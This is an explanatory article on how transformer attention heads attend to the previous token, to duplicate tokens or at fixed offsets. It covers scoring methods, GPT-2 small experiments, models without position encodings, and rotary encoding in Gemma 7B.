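# Previous-token, duplicate-token and fixed-offset attention heads in transformers

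## What these attention heads are and how they are measured

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Most of its parameters process each position in the sequence separately. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At each position, a head writes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

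A previous-token head attends mainly to the position immediately before the current one. A fixed-offset head attends mainly to the position a constant number of places back, so a previous-token head is a fixed-offset head with offset 1. A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. These heads matter largely because later heads use their output. The best-known of these later heads is the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and usually depends on a previous-token head to do so.

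Research on these heads belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network. Much of the basic work dates from 2021 to 2024 and concerns GPT-2 small or toy models with one or two layers; studies from 2025 and 2026 extend it to newer models. Researchers ask how a head's weights produce its rule, what the head then writes, which other parts of the model use that output, how common such heads are across models, and whether a head that fits the rule is strictly single-purpose or only roughly so.

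### Inside an attention head

Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (a list of numbers learned in training). Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. In GPT-2 small, the vector has 768 entries. The standard account of how heads use it comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which studies toy transformers made only of attention layers and leaves out biases and layer normalization (a rescaling step) to simplify the algebra.

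Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. In GPT-2 small each of these has 64 entries. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$, which is large when the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ point in similar directions. (Implementations usually divide it by a constant as well.) The causal mask then sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so that a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Finally, the softmax function converts the scores that remain into positive weights that sum to one:

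$$S_{i,j} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}} \quad \text{for } j \le i.$$

The full grid of weights $S$ is the attention pattern. Some papers use "attention score" for the weights after the softmax.

The head uses the weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value makes the structure easier to see:

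$$\text{score}_{i,j} = x_i^{\top} \left(W_Q^{\top} W_K\right) x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} S_{i,j} \left(W_O W_V\right) x_j.$$

The matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ belongs to the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$ belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies and writes. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment. If we run one of their attention-only models, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity they consider is in the choice of where to attend.

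The names "previous-token head" and "duplicate-token head" describe only the QK circuit. Two heads can both attend to the previous token but write entirely different information to the residual stream, and this difference would not appear in their attention patterns.

### How position reaches the attention score

To follow a rule such as "one place back", a head needs information about position, which the scores above contain only if the architecture supplies it. GPT-2 learns one vector for each absolute position and adds it to the token's embedding at the input, so every query and key can contain information about position as well as about the token.

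Many newer models use a relative scheme instead, most often rotary position encoding, or RoPE. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position, with a different frequency for each pair. The attention score between a rotated query and key then depends on position only through the distance $i - j$. RoPE adds no position vector to the residual stream, so an OV circuit cannot copy one from one position to another, as it can in GPT-2.

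The causal mask can also supply position information without any positional encoding. Without the mask or an encoding, shuffling the other tokens would leave a head's output unchanged. With the mask, position $i$ can attend to exactly $i$ tokens, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of $1/i$. Later layers can in principle recover the position from that weight.

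### The three rules on one sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". This prompt has 14 tokens, counting the comma, with "John" at positions 4 and 10 and "to" at positions 6 and 14.

| Current token | Previous-token head attends to | Head with offset 2 attends to | Duplicate-token head attends to |
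|---|---|---|---|
| "went" (5) | "John" (4) | "and" (3) | no earlier copy |
| "John" (10) | the comma (9) | "store" (8) | "John" (4) |
| "to" (14) | "drink" (13) | "a" (12) | "to" (6) |

A duplicate-token head has to attend six places back for "John" but eight for "to". The attention of an idealized duplicate-token head doesn't depend on this distance, whereas an idealized fixed-offset head always attends at the same offset, whatever the tokens are.

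At "went", a duplicate-token head has no earlier occurrence to match, but its attention weights must still sum to one. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads in this situation sometimes attend to particular tokens whose value vectors are small, so they move little information even though the attention weight is large. They therefore plotted value-weighted patterns, in which each weight $S_{i,j}$ is multiplied by the length of the value vector at $j$. The commonly used scores are computed from the raw weights, without this correction.

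### The offset score

To measure how far a head follows a fixed-offset rule, researchers average the attention it pays to the position $\Delta$ places back. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, give the general form, which they call the average slash score because the relevant weights form a diagonal line across the attention pattern:

$$\text{offset score}(\Delta) = \text{mean over prompts of } \frac{1}{N - \Delta} \sum_{i = \Delta + 1}^{N} S_{i,\, i - \Delta},$$

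where $N$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. Suppose a head produces the following pattern on the first four tokens of the example. Each row is the position that attends, and each column a position that receives attention.

| | "When" | "Mary" | "and" | "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Mary" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "and" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "John" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

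For offset 1, the weights just below the main diagonal are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.7, a high score. For offset 2, the weights are 0.1 and 0.1, so the score is 0.1. Offset 0 measures attention to the current token itself, and its score is (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.4. This score is misleading because the first token can attend only to itself, which gives every head a weight of 1.0 at that position.

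The score for offset 1 has a related distortion. A head that always put its entire weight on the first token would have weights of 1, 0 and 0 just below the diagonal and would score 0.33 without following the previous-token rule. A single entry hardly affects the score in a long prompt, but heads often give the first few tokens a disproportionate share of attention. Cheng and colleagues therefore left out every weight that involved positions 1 to 4. They computed the score on 500 prompts from LongBenchV2, a benchmark of long documents, and cut each prompt to 6,000 tokens.

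### The duplicate score and the use of random tokens

Ordinary text is a poor test of either rule because position, grammar and meaning vary together. A head that attended from each noun to its article would look like a previous-token head on "the store" and "a drink". A head that attended from each name to any earlier name would put some of its attention on the first "John" when it reached the second, and could be mistaken for a duplicate-token head. Random tokens remove these alternatives, since no grammar links one token to the next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses repeated random sequences for the same reason, because on real text a head that attends to plausible continuations can be mistaken for one that detects repetition.

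Wang and colleagues drew 100 tokens uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and repeated the sequence once, for a total of 200. The duplicate score is the average attention from each token in the second half to its copy in the first. With a sequence of length $n$,

$$\text{duplicate score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i = n + 1}^{2n} S_{i,\, i - n},$$

averaged over many such sequences. They took previous-token scores from the same data. The vocabulary holds about 50,000 tokens, so accidental repeats within a half are rare; by simple probability, roughly one sequence in ten contains any.

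This formula is the offset score with $\Delta = n$. Every copy sits 100 places after its original, so a head that always attended 100 places back would get a perfect duplicate score without comparing any tokens. The risk is probably small for a single unusual offset like 100, but it is easy to remove. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) removes it by making the second half of the probe a random permutation of the first. Each token still has exactly one designated earlier copy, but the distance to it varies between tokens, so no fixed offset matches every copy.

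Tests on random tokens can also miss behavior that depends on real language. In the sentence about Mary and John, head 0.10 of GPT-2 small (layer 0, head 10, both counted from zero) attends from the second "John" to the first, though it spreads some attention over the tokens between them. Wang and colleagues called it a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head. It does not stand out on random tokens. On web text, they found that it mostly attends to the current token, but attends to an earlier copy when the current token is a repeated name. Whether such a head counts as a duplicate-token head depends on whether it must attend to earlier copies of all tokens or only of some.

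### Where the threshold falls

Heads do not fall into neat groups by score. Olsson and colleagues wrote that measurements of induction heads form "a continuum", although a clear subset of heads scores far above chance. They found the distribution of scores less sharp in their larger models than in their small ones. A single head can also mix attention patterns. The previous-token head in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues attends mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the token two places back.

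Labeling a head therefore requires a threshold. Cheng and colleagues count a head as following an offset if its score is at least 0.1. In a prompt of 6,000 tokens, a head with evenly spread attention would score about 0.0014 at offset 1, so the threshold is some seventy times higher. A head can still pass while sending nine-tenths of its attention elsewhere. They acknowledge that a low threshold admits too many heads to be informative and a high one misses real cases. With a much lower threshold, they also find heads that follow offsets beyond 1,000, with scores on the order of 0.001.

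Prompt length also affects the result, because of the softmax. If the position one place back always has an attention score 5 points above every other position, it receives 94 percent of the weight when there are 10 other positions, 13 percent when there are 1,000, and only 2 percent when there are 6,000. The same head would pass a threshold of 0.1 in the first two cases and fail it in the third. Offset scores from prompts of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable, and neither are counts of heads based on those scores.

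Some researchers rank heads instead of setting a cutoff. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) remeasured GPT-2 small and applied the previous-token label to any of the ten highest-scoring heads that had no other label. Wang and colleagues had named only two previous-token heads, 4.11 and 2.2, because they started with heads that affected how the model completed their sentences and used random tokens only as a later check. Yamagiwa and colleagues also replaced the fuzzy head 0.10 with 0.5 in the list of duplicate-token heads, because 0.5 had the highest duplicate score of any head in the model.

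A score's name may not match what it measures. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the "induction score" is the average attention to the previous occurrence of the current token. This is the duplicate-token pattern, whereas an induction head usually means one that attends to the position just after that occurrence. The study also measures attention only from the position where the model makes its prediction, while the offset score averages over the whole prompt, so the same head could score high on one measure and low on the other.

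## Finding the previous token with learned position vectors and the causal mask

The simplest design for a previous-token head in GPT-2 would use the model's learned position vectors as a lookup table. The query at position $i$ contains the position vector $p_i$. The key matrix maps $p_j$ to $p_{j+1}$, so the query and key match only when $j + 1 = i$, meaning $j$ is the position of the previous token.

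Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, give explicit matrices for this design, which they take from earlier work by Bietti and colleagues. The query matrix is the identity, and for sequences of up to $T$ tokens the key matrix is

$$W_K = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^{\top}.$$

They assume that all token embeddings and position vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, which is nearly true of random vectors with many entries. The input at position $j$ is $x_j = e_j + p_j$, where $e_j$ is the token embedding. When $W_K$ multiplies this input, the token part vanishes, and so does every term of the sum except the one with $t - 1 = j$. The key is therefore $p_{j+1}$, and the attention score is

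$$q_i \cdot k_j = (e_i + p_i) \cdot p_{j+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = i - 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the previous token scores 1 and every other token scores 0, the softmax gives the previous token a weight of only $e/(e + i - 1)$, where $e$ is now Euler's number. This is 0.23 at position 10 and 0.03 at position 100. Multiplying $W_K$ by about 9.2 would raise the weight at position 100 to 0.99, so the same design can produce a sharp head with larger weights.

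However, the lookup table needs a separate entry for every position. Wang and Sato trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 128 tokens and tested them on sequences of 256. With absolute position vectors, the attention score of the previous-token head fell from 0.55 over the first 128 positions to 0.20 over all 256. With a relative encoding, the score stayed nearly constant, at 0.95 and 0.93.

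### Blurring the position vectors of GPT-2 small

A 2023 post on an online research forum tested whether GPT-2 small uses such a lookup and found that it works differently. The model's 1,024 position vectors form a helix when plotted along the three directions in which they vary most. Neighboring positions therefore have similar vectors, whereas the vectors in the textbook design are orthogonal.

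The test blurred these vectors by replacing each group of ten consecutive ones with their average. Up to ten positions would then have identical vectors, so a lookup head could not tell them apart. Yet the attention patterns of heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 hardly changed. On a prompt whose correct continuation depended on the order of "apple" and "orange", the model still gave the right word a probability above 99 percent. Performance started to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100. A quick look at plots for all 144 heads suggested that blurring had little effect on most of them, except 0.4 and 0.7.

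The blurred vectors still give each token's approximate position. What they lack is the order within each group of ten, and the causal mask can restore it. Suppose a head in an early layer spreads its attention evenly over the current position and all earlier ones. The position information it gathers is a running mean:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{i} \sum_{j \le i} p_j, \qquad m_{i+1} - m_i = \frac{p_{i+1} - m_i}{i+1}.$$

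Within a blurred group, $p_{i+1}$ equals $p_i$, but the mean still moves a little further toward the group's vector at each step. Ten positions that enter the layer with the same position vector therefore leave it with ten different ones, in order. (The first group is an exception, because there the mean already equals the group's vector.)

If later heads rely on information gathered in this way, interfering with earlier attention should disrupt them. An experiment in the post prevented every fifth position from attending to the position before it in layers 0 to 3, but left the position vectors intact. This disrupted the pattern of head 4.11, so 4.11 depends on earlier attention to the previous position. The experiment can't show which earlier heads matter, because the edit affects all of them at once.

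### Rising scores and a dip at the current token

One experiment isolated the position information available to later heads by giving GPT-2 small a prompt of one token repeated 1,024 times. Because the token is the same everywhere, subtracting the average residual stream leaves only the part that varies with position. At layer 2, this part forms a second helix. It lies in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the first (the angles between the two spaces are 8 to 10 degrees), but the two curves are clearly different. A layer-2 head tuned to the original position vectors would decode the new ones incorrectly.

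Head 2.2 reads this second helix without looking up a particular point on it. A query that pointed toward the target position would give neighboring positions almost the same score as the target. Suppose, as a simplification, that the positions lie on a circle and each is a small angle $\varphi$ further around than the last. A query that points at the target gives a position $k$ steps away a score proportional to $\cos(k\varphi)$, or about $1 - k^2\varphi^2/2$. A query along the tangent at the target gives it $\sin(k\varphi)$, or about $k\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is 0.1, one step changes the first score by 0.005 and the second by 0.1, twenty times as much. The larger difference matters because token embeddings and the outputs of other heads also have components in these directions, which add noise to the scores.

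The raw scores of head 2.2 follow the tangent version. Around the current position, they rise toward later tokens instead of peaking at the previous one. The causal mask removes the later tokens, which would leave the current token with the highest score. But the head also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself, so the previous token ends up with the highest score.

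The table below shows invented scores for the token "went" in the sentence about Mary and John. The scores rise by 1 at each position, and the current token's match with itself lowers its score by 4.

| | "When" | "Mary" | "and" | "John" | "went" | "to" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| With the dip at "went" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| After the mask | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
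| Weights after softmax | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Without the dip, "went" would give 0.64 of its attention to itself and only 0.23 to "John". Even with the dip, the head is imprecise, since "and" receives almost a quarter of the attention. Heads 2.2 and 3.3 are about as imprecise in practice, since on average they give the previous token roughly twice as much attention as all other tokens combined.

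### How head 4.11 becomes more precise

Head 4.11 gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. If rising scores alone produced this pattern, they would have to increase by about 4.6 at every position. The head's raw scores instead peak at the previous token and have no dip at the current token.

A head can find tokens that match the current one by comparing content, but a token's content doesn't show that it comes just before the current token, so an earlier layer must have written information that links the two. The post names six earlier heads that could do this (1.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.7), all of which show the dip, and concludes that 4.11 aggregates their outputs. The early heads may copy information about token $i-1$ to position $i$, where the query of 4.11 uses it to find the matching key at $i-1$. Each early head also copies some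 information from other tokens, but if they all favor the previous one, their combined output identifies it more clearly than the output of any single head.

A second blurring test supports this account. The author averaged the position information in the residual stream itself, again in groups of ten. Blurring it just before head 2.2 badly damaged that head's pattern, but blurring it just before head 4.11 had little effect. By layer 4, the information that 4.11 uses is no longer mainly in the position vectors.

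The account also explains why head 4.11 has difficulty finding the previous token when two identical tokens occur in a row. The early heads give a lower score to every token that matches the current one, which in this case includes the previous token. If "John" were identical to "went" in the table, its score would fall from 3 to −1 and its weight from 0.62 to 0.03. Most of the attention would move to "and", two places back. A head that looked up positions directly would not have this difficulty.

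All of this comes from one forum post about one model, and much of the evidence is attention patterns on individual prompts. The post examines a handful of the 69 heads whose strongest average attention is to the previous token. There appears to be no published replication of the full mechanism, in GPT-2 small or any other model. The blurring tests are good evidence against a direct lookup in the three heads tested. The claim that 4.11 aggregates the six earlier heads is less certain, because it is based on the scores and interventions, and the post does not trace each head's output into 4.11.

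### One attention layer without position encodings

If the mask can restore fine-grained order in GPT-2, a model might not need position vectors. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models without them and found them competitive with standard ones. They also trained probes, small predictors of a given property from a model's internal vectors, and recovered absolute positions throughout the network. They conjecture that the model uses the mask to estimate how many tokens precede each position.

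A head that has only rough information about a token's position may still be unable to attend exactly one place back. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove that a single head without position encodings cannot do so reliably. By their definition, for any maximum length and any error $\epsilon > 0$, some setting of the head's weights must make every position give more than $1 - \epsilon$ of its attention to the previous token.

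The proof needs only a start token followed by two copies of the same token. Without position encodings, the two copies have identical embeddings and therefore identical keys. The third position must give both the same score. Write $a_{3,1}$ for its score with the start token and $a_{3,2} = a_{3,3}$ for its score with each copy. The weight on the previous token is then

$$S_{3,2} = \frac{e^{a_{3,2}}}{e^{a_{3,1}} + 2e^{a_{3,2}}} = \frac{1}{e^{a_{3,1} - a_{3,2}} + 2} < \frac{1}{2}.$$

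No choice of weights can raise this above one half, so the head fails the definition.

This counterexample relies on repeated tokens, as do the inputs that confuse head 4.11, but the problem also occurs when every token is different. If the input is four different tokens in the order A, B, C, D, then in a single attention layer without position encodings, the scores that D gives to the other three depend only on what the tokens are. If B and C change places, D still gives each of them the same weight as before, so it cannot attend almost entirely to C in the first order and almost entirely to B in the second.

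Ziming Liu trained small models that show this limit in practice. In a blog post from January 2026, Liu, in *Sparse attention 2*, used one attention layer with no position vectors and trained it to output the second-to-last token of its input. With an input of only two tokens, the model succeeded. Its token embeddings spread out around a circle, and the learned query and key matrices made the score approximately

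$$-(a^2 + b^2)\,(E_1 \cdot E_2),$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the embeddings of the two tokens and $a$ and $b$ are about 13 and 3. A vector on a circle has a larger dot product with itself than with any other vector on it, so the minus sign gives the current token the lowest score. The model found the previous token by avoiding the current one. With longer inputs, it could still avoid the current token but could not tell the earlier ones apart. For an input of four tokens, it could do no better than choose among the first three with equal probability.

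Liu's toy model learned this dip at the current token independently of GPT-2, which makes that part of the forum post's account more believable. But the toy model has nothing like the rising scores, and without them the dip is not enough to find the previous token.

Liu's follow-up, *Sparse attention 4*, added learned position vectors to the same model, with inputs of four tokens and a vocabulary of 30. The position vector for the previous token moved in the opposite direction from the other three. The learned matrices gave low scores to position vectors on the same side as the current one and high scores to those on the opposite side, so the previous token received the most attention. The solution was approximate and got worse with a larger vocabulary or a longer input.

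This is a third way to find the previous token, different from the textbook lookup and the method in GPT-2 small. It probably wouldn't extend to a real language model, because the toy model has to find the previous token only from the last position. If every position had to do so, each position vector would have to be on the opposite side from the one before it. The sides would then alternate, so the first and third tokens would both be on the opposite side from the fourth.

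### How additional layers recover the order

Barbero and colleagues state that their proof covers a head operating in isolation, so it does not rule out previous-token attention in deeper layers. They cite an earlier proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that several layers can recover absolute position, but consider it of limited practical relevance because it relies on a general theorem about what neural networks can approximate. They also found a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model with rotary position encoding. Their proof implies that a reliable head of this kind could not exist there without any position encoding.

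Their own counterexample shows what a second layer adds. Let a first-layer head spread its attention evenly over the start token and the two identical tokens. If $v_s$ is the value vector of the start token and $v_x$ that of the repeated token, the head's weighted averages at the second and third positions are

$$\frac{v_s + v_x}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{v_s + 2v_x}{3}.$$

The two copies now have different residual streams, so the step in the proof that showed their keys were equal no longer applies. A second-layer head can therefore give them different scores.

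Wang and Sato use this possibility to prove that a three-layer transformer without position encodings can implement an induction head. The first layer recovers each token's position, the second attends to the previous token, and the third completes the induction step. For the second layer, their proof assumes a stricter mask that prevents a position from attending to itself. The previous token is then the latest one visible, so scores that rise with position are enough to select it. A standard transformer allows a position to attend to itself, so it would also need something like the dip in GPT-2 small. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

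If every token in the input is the same, a model with only the causal mask cannot find the previous token, however many layers it has. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that every head in every layer of such a model then spreads its attention evenly. In the first layer, identical inputs produce identical scores, and the average of identical value vectors is that same vector, so every later layer also receives identical inputs. At least one token has to differ, as the start token does in the example above. The second helix in GPT-2 small, which the forum post measured on a single repeated token, must therefore derive from the learned position vectors.

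Sequence length is a more practical limit. The $1/i$ share that an evenly attending head gives the first token changes by about 0.011 between positions 9 and 10, but only about 0.000001 between positions 999 and 1,000. A later head would have to multiply that difference by about 90 in the first case and about a million in the second to produce a one-point gap in the attention score.

*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing an attention layer's outputs at different positions. NoPE means no position encoding. When each position averages over everything before it, the outputs at positions 990 and 1,000 share 99 percent of their terms. In untrained models, the outputs late in an 8,000-token sequence were too similar to resolve most distances.

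The problem largely disappears if some layers can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Dawes and colleagues derive that when attention is spread evenly over a window of $w$ tokens, outputs $d$ places apart have a cosine similarity of about $1 - d/w$, and zero once their windows no longer overlap. With a window of 128, the similarity is 0.99 for outputs one place apart and 0.92 for outputs ten places apart, however long the sequence is. With attention over the whole sequence, these similarities are 0.9995 and 0.995 at position 1,000.

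Dawes and colleagues trained models of up to about 350 million parameters in which local layers alternate with global layers that have no position encoding. The global layers learned to score nearby tokens higher, and the effect grew stronger during training. This gradual preference for recent tokens is much less precise than attention to the token exactly one place back. The local layers in the main experiments used rotary encoding, which favors nearby tokens within the window, but nearby outputs were also similar when they removed it. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model released in 2026, likewise combines local mixing with global attention that has no position encoding.

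## Attending at a fixed distance with rotary position encoding

With rotary position encoding (RoPE), a single head in the first layer can attend to the previous token without position vectors or the output of earlier heads. Because RoPE makes the attention score depend on the distance between tokens, the same learned weights can favor the token one place back at position 10 and at position 5,000.

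### The score as a sum of cosines

Each pair of coordinates that RoPE rotates is a vector in a plane, with a length and an angle. Suppose that before rotation the $l$-th pair of the query at position $i$ has angle $\alpha_{i,l}$, and the $l$-th pair of the key at position $j$ has angle $\beta_{j,l}$. RoPE adds $i\theta_l$ to the query's angle and $j\theta_l$ to the key's, where $\theta_l$ is the frequency of the pair in radians per token. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors with $d$ entries, the score is therefore

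$$\text{score}_{i,j} = \sum_{l=1}^{d/2} \|q_i^{(l)}\|\, \|k_j^{(l)}\| \cos\big(\theta_l (i-j) + \alpha_{i,l} - \beta_{j,l}\big).$$

The fastest pair rotates by 1 radian per token and completes a turn in about 6.3 tokens. Each later pair is slower than the one before by a constant factor. In Gemma 7B, which has 128 pairs per head, the slowest takes almost 60,000 tokens to complete a turn.

The lengths and angles in this formula still depend on what the tokens are. But if every token had the same query and the same key before rotation, they would be constants, and the score would depend only on the distance $\Delta = i - j$:

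$$\text{score}(\Delta) = \sum_{l=1}^{d/2} A_l \cos(\theta_l \Delta + \varphi_l).$$

Here $A_l$ is the product of the two lengths and $\varphi_l$ is the query's angle minus the key's. Cheng and colleagues use this formula to explain fixed-offset heads in general.

The head can favor any distance $r$. If $\varphi_l = -r\theta_l$ for every pair, all the cosines equal 1 at $\Delta = r$, so the score is highest there. The key is then a copy of the query already rotated forward by $r$ steps of RoPE.

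Su and colleagues, who introduced RoPE, argued that it makes attention scores decay with distance. Barbero and colleagues point out that this argument depends on the query and key being aligned before rotation. If the key's angle starts ahead of the query's, the score can rise with distance before it falls. With random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance.

### A peak one place back

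A single pair with a frequency of 1 radian per token can favor the previous token if $\varphi = -1$. Its score is $A\cos(\Delta - 1)$, which equals $A$ at distance 1 and $0.54A$ at distances 0 and 2. But the score rises again to $0.96A$ at distance 7, because six more tokens add 6 radians, which is almost a full turn.

A second pair with half the frequency, the same $A$ and $\varphi = -0.5$ removes this false peak, because its contribution at distance 7 almost exactly cancels the first pair's.

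| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radian per token | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 radian per token | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | −0.99 | 0.98 |
| Sum, in units of $A$ | 1.42 | 2.00 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 1.88 |

If $A$ is 10, the fast pair alone gives the previous token 59 percent of the attention at position 8, because the token seven places back gets most of the rest. With both pairs, the share rises to 99 percent, but it falls to 68 percent at position 15 because the two pairs nearly realign at distances 13 and 14. Adding a third pair at 0.25 radian per token raises the share at position 15 back above 99 percent. The next serious false peak is then at distance 26, where the score is $2.99A$ against a maximum of $3A$.

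The slower pairs do little to separate the previous token from its immediate neighbors. A pair with frequency $\theta$ gives the previous token a lead over each neighbor of

$$A(1 - \cos\theta) \approx \frac{A\theta^2}{2}.$$

This is $0.46A$ at 1 radian per token, $0.12A$ at 0.5 and $0.005A$ at 0.1. A sharp previous-token head therefore needs large values of $A_l$ for its fastest pairs and enough weight on medium frequencies to cancel the false peaks further back.

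### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues looked for this arrangement in Gemma 7B by measuring the average length of each query and key pair on ten Shakespeare quotations. A pair can contribute at most the product of these two lengths to the score. In most heads, the slowest pairs were the longest. Two heads in the first layer, numbers 5 and 8, stood out for using the fastest pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one, apparently whatever the tokens are. Counted from zero, they are probably heads 0.4 and 0.7, which Cheng and colleagues found to have the highest first-layer scores for offsets 0 and 1, respectively. A head in the last layer that attends to the current token also relies mainly on the fastest pairs.

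The worked example follows Barbero and colleagues' proof that one head with RoPE can attend to the previous token as sharply as required. Every token has the same query, and every key is that query rotated forward by one step. A nonzero whole number of radians is never a whole number of turns, so even a single pair rotating at 1 radian per token gives its highest score only at distance 1. Scaling up the query and key increases the gap between this score and the others, so for any fixed maximum length the weight on the previous token approaches 1. A head without position encoding cannot do this on its own, as the repeated-token proof shows.

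The proof allows the query and key to be arbitrarily large, and a head using only one pair of dimensions would need them to be very large. At 1 radian per token, the token 711 places back is rotated 710 radians further than the previous token. This is almost exactly 113 full turns, so the two tokens get nearly the same score. $A$ would have to exceed 500 million for their scores to differ by even one point. A second pair at 0.5 radian per token removes this false peak because it is half a turn out of alignment at that distance. In practice, then, a precise head depends on combining frequencies, which the proof does not require.

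Barbero and colleagues describe the heads in Gemma 7B as "strikingly similar" to their construction. To test this, they compared the heads' scores with the maximum that a perfectly aligned query and key of the same lengths would reach. The first-layer head that attends to the current token reached roughly 70 to 80 percent of that maximum. The previous-token head reached only 18 to 45 percent on the seven tokens they list, so it follows the construction much more loosely. They attribute this to the fact that it is harder to learn a different rotation for each pair.

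The head's attention is still sharp because the softmax depends on differences between scores. On those seven tokens, the previous token scored between 13.7 and 35.3, while the current token never scored above 5.2. The smallest gap between the two was 10.6, which gives the previous token about 40,000 times as much weight as the current one.

Another head in Gemma 7B combines distance with content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The fast pairs restrict the apostrophe match to one place back. A very slow pair, rotating about 0.0002 radian per token, makes the start token the default by raising its score and lowering every other token's. The start token scores about 2, an apostrophe one place back about 7, and other tokens between about 0 and −12. The slow pair makes only a quarter turn over Gemma's full context of 8,000 tokens,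 so the default is nearly independent of distance.

To see how much a model depends on different frequencies, Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma that rotated different sets of pairs. On Wikipedia text, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 4.46 with ordinary RoPE and 4.86 without any rotation. Rotating only the fastest quarter of the pairs gave 4.53, which is most of the improvement. But leaving the fastest quarter unrotated and rotating the rest gave 4.46, the same as ordinary RoPE. The fastest pair in that model turned only about 0.1 radian per token, and at that speed the lead over a neighboring token is just $0.005A$. Perplexity alone doesn't show whether such models form previous-token heads with much larger queries and keys or predict text about as well without sharp ones.

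### Why queries and keys hardly vary

The cosine formula assumes that a head's queries and keys are almost the same for every token, which is surprising given how much tokens differ. Cheng and colleagues tested this assumption in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They collected a head's queries across a prompt, before rotation, and found the single direction that best fits them. If every query were a multiple of the same vector, this direction would account for 100 percent of their total squared length, and the matrix of queries would have rank one.

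In heads with offsets from 0 to 4, the best direction accounted on average for more than 90 percent of either the queries or the keys in each model. In Gemma's head 0.7, it accounted for 89 percent of the queries and 94 percent of the keys, compared with 34 percent of the residual stream that the head reads. The lengths of the queries and keys varied by at most 12 percent on average.

This near-constancy is not a property of the weight matrices or the residual stream alone. In head 0.7, accounting for 95 percent of the query matrix $W_Q$ takes 122 directions, and accounting for 95 percent of the residual stream takes 180, but two directions are enough for the queries. Cheng and colleagues traced the cause in the first layer, where the input consists of token embeddings. In Gemma and, less clearly, in Llama, the embeddings lie roughly on a cone, meaning that they all make a similar angle with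 one axis $v$. We can write each embedding as

$$x = c\,v + u,$$

where $c$ is nearly the same for every token and $u$ is the part that differs. The query is then $c\,W_Q v + W_Q u$. If $W_Q$ amplifies $v$ much more than it amplifies $u$, the shared term dominates and all the queries point in almost the same direction. The same argument applies to the keys. (In a simplified model whose embeddings lie on a cone, they also prove that training produces a previous-token head.)

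Qwen2.5 adds a learned bias vector to every query and key, which is a simpler possible source of constancy. If the bias is much larger than the token-dependent part, it has the same effect as the cone axis. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this happens, but one sentence in their paper contradicts that by describing the biases as much smaller than the token-dependent part. The cone can't be the explanation in Qwen's first layer, because Qwen's embeddings do not line up with a single direction of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ as they do in the other two models. For heads in later layers, the near-constancy is well documented but its source is unclear.

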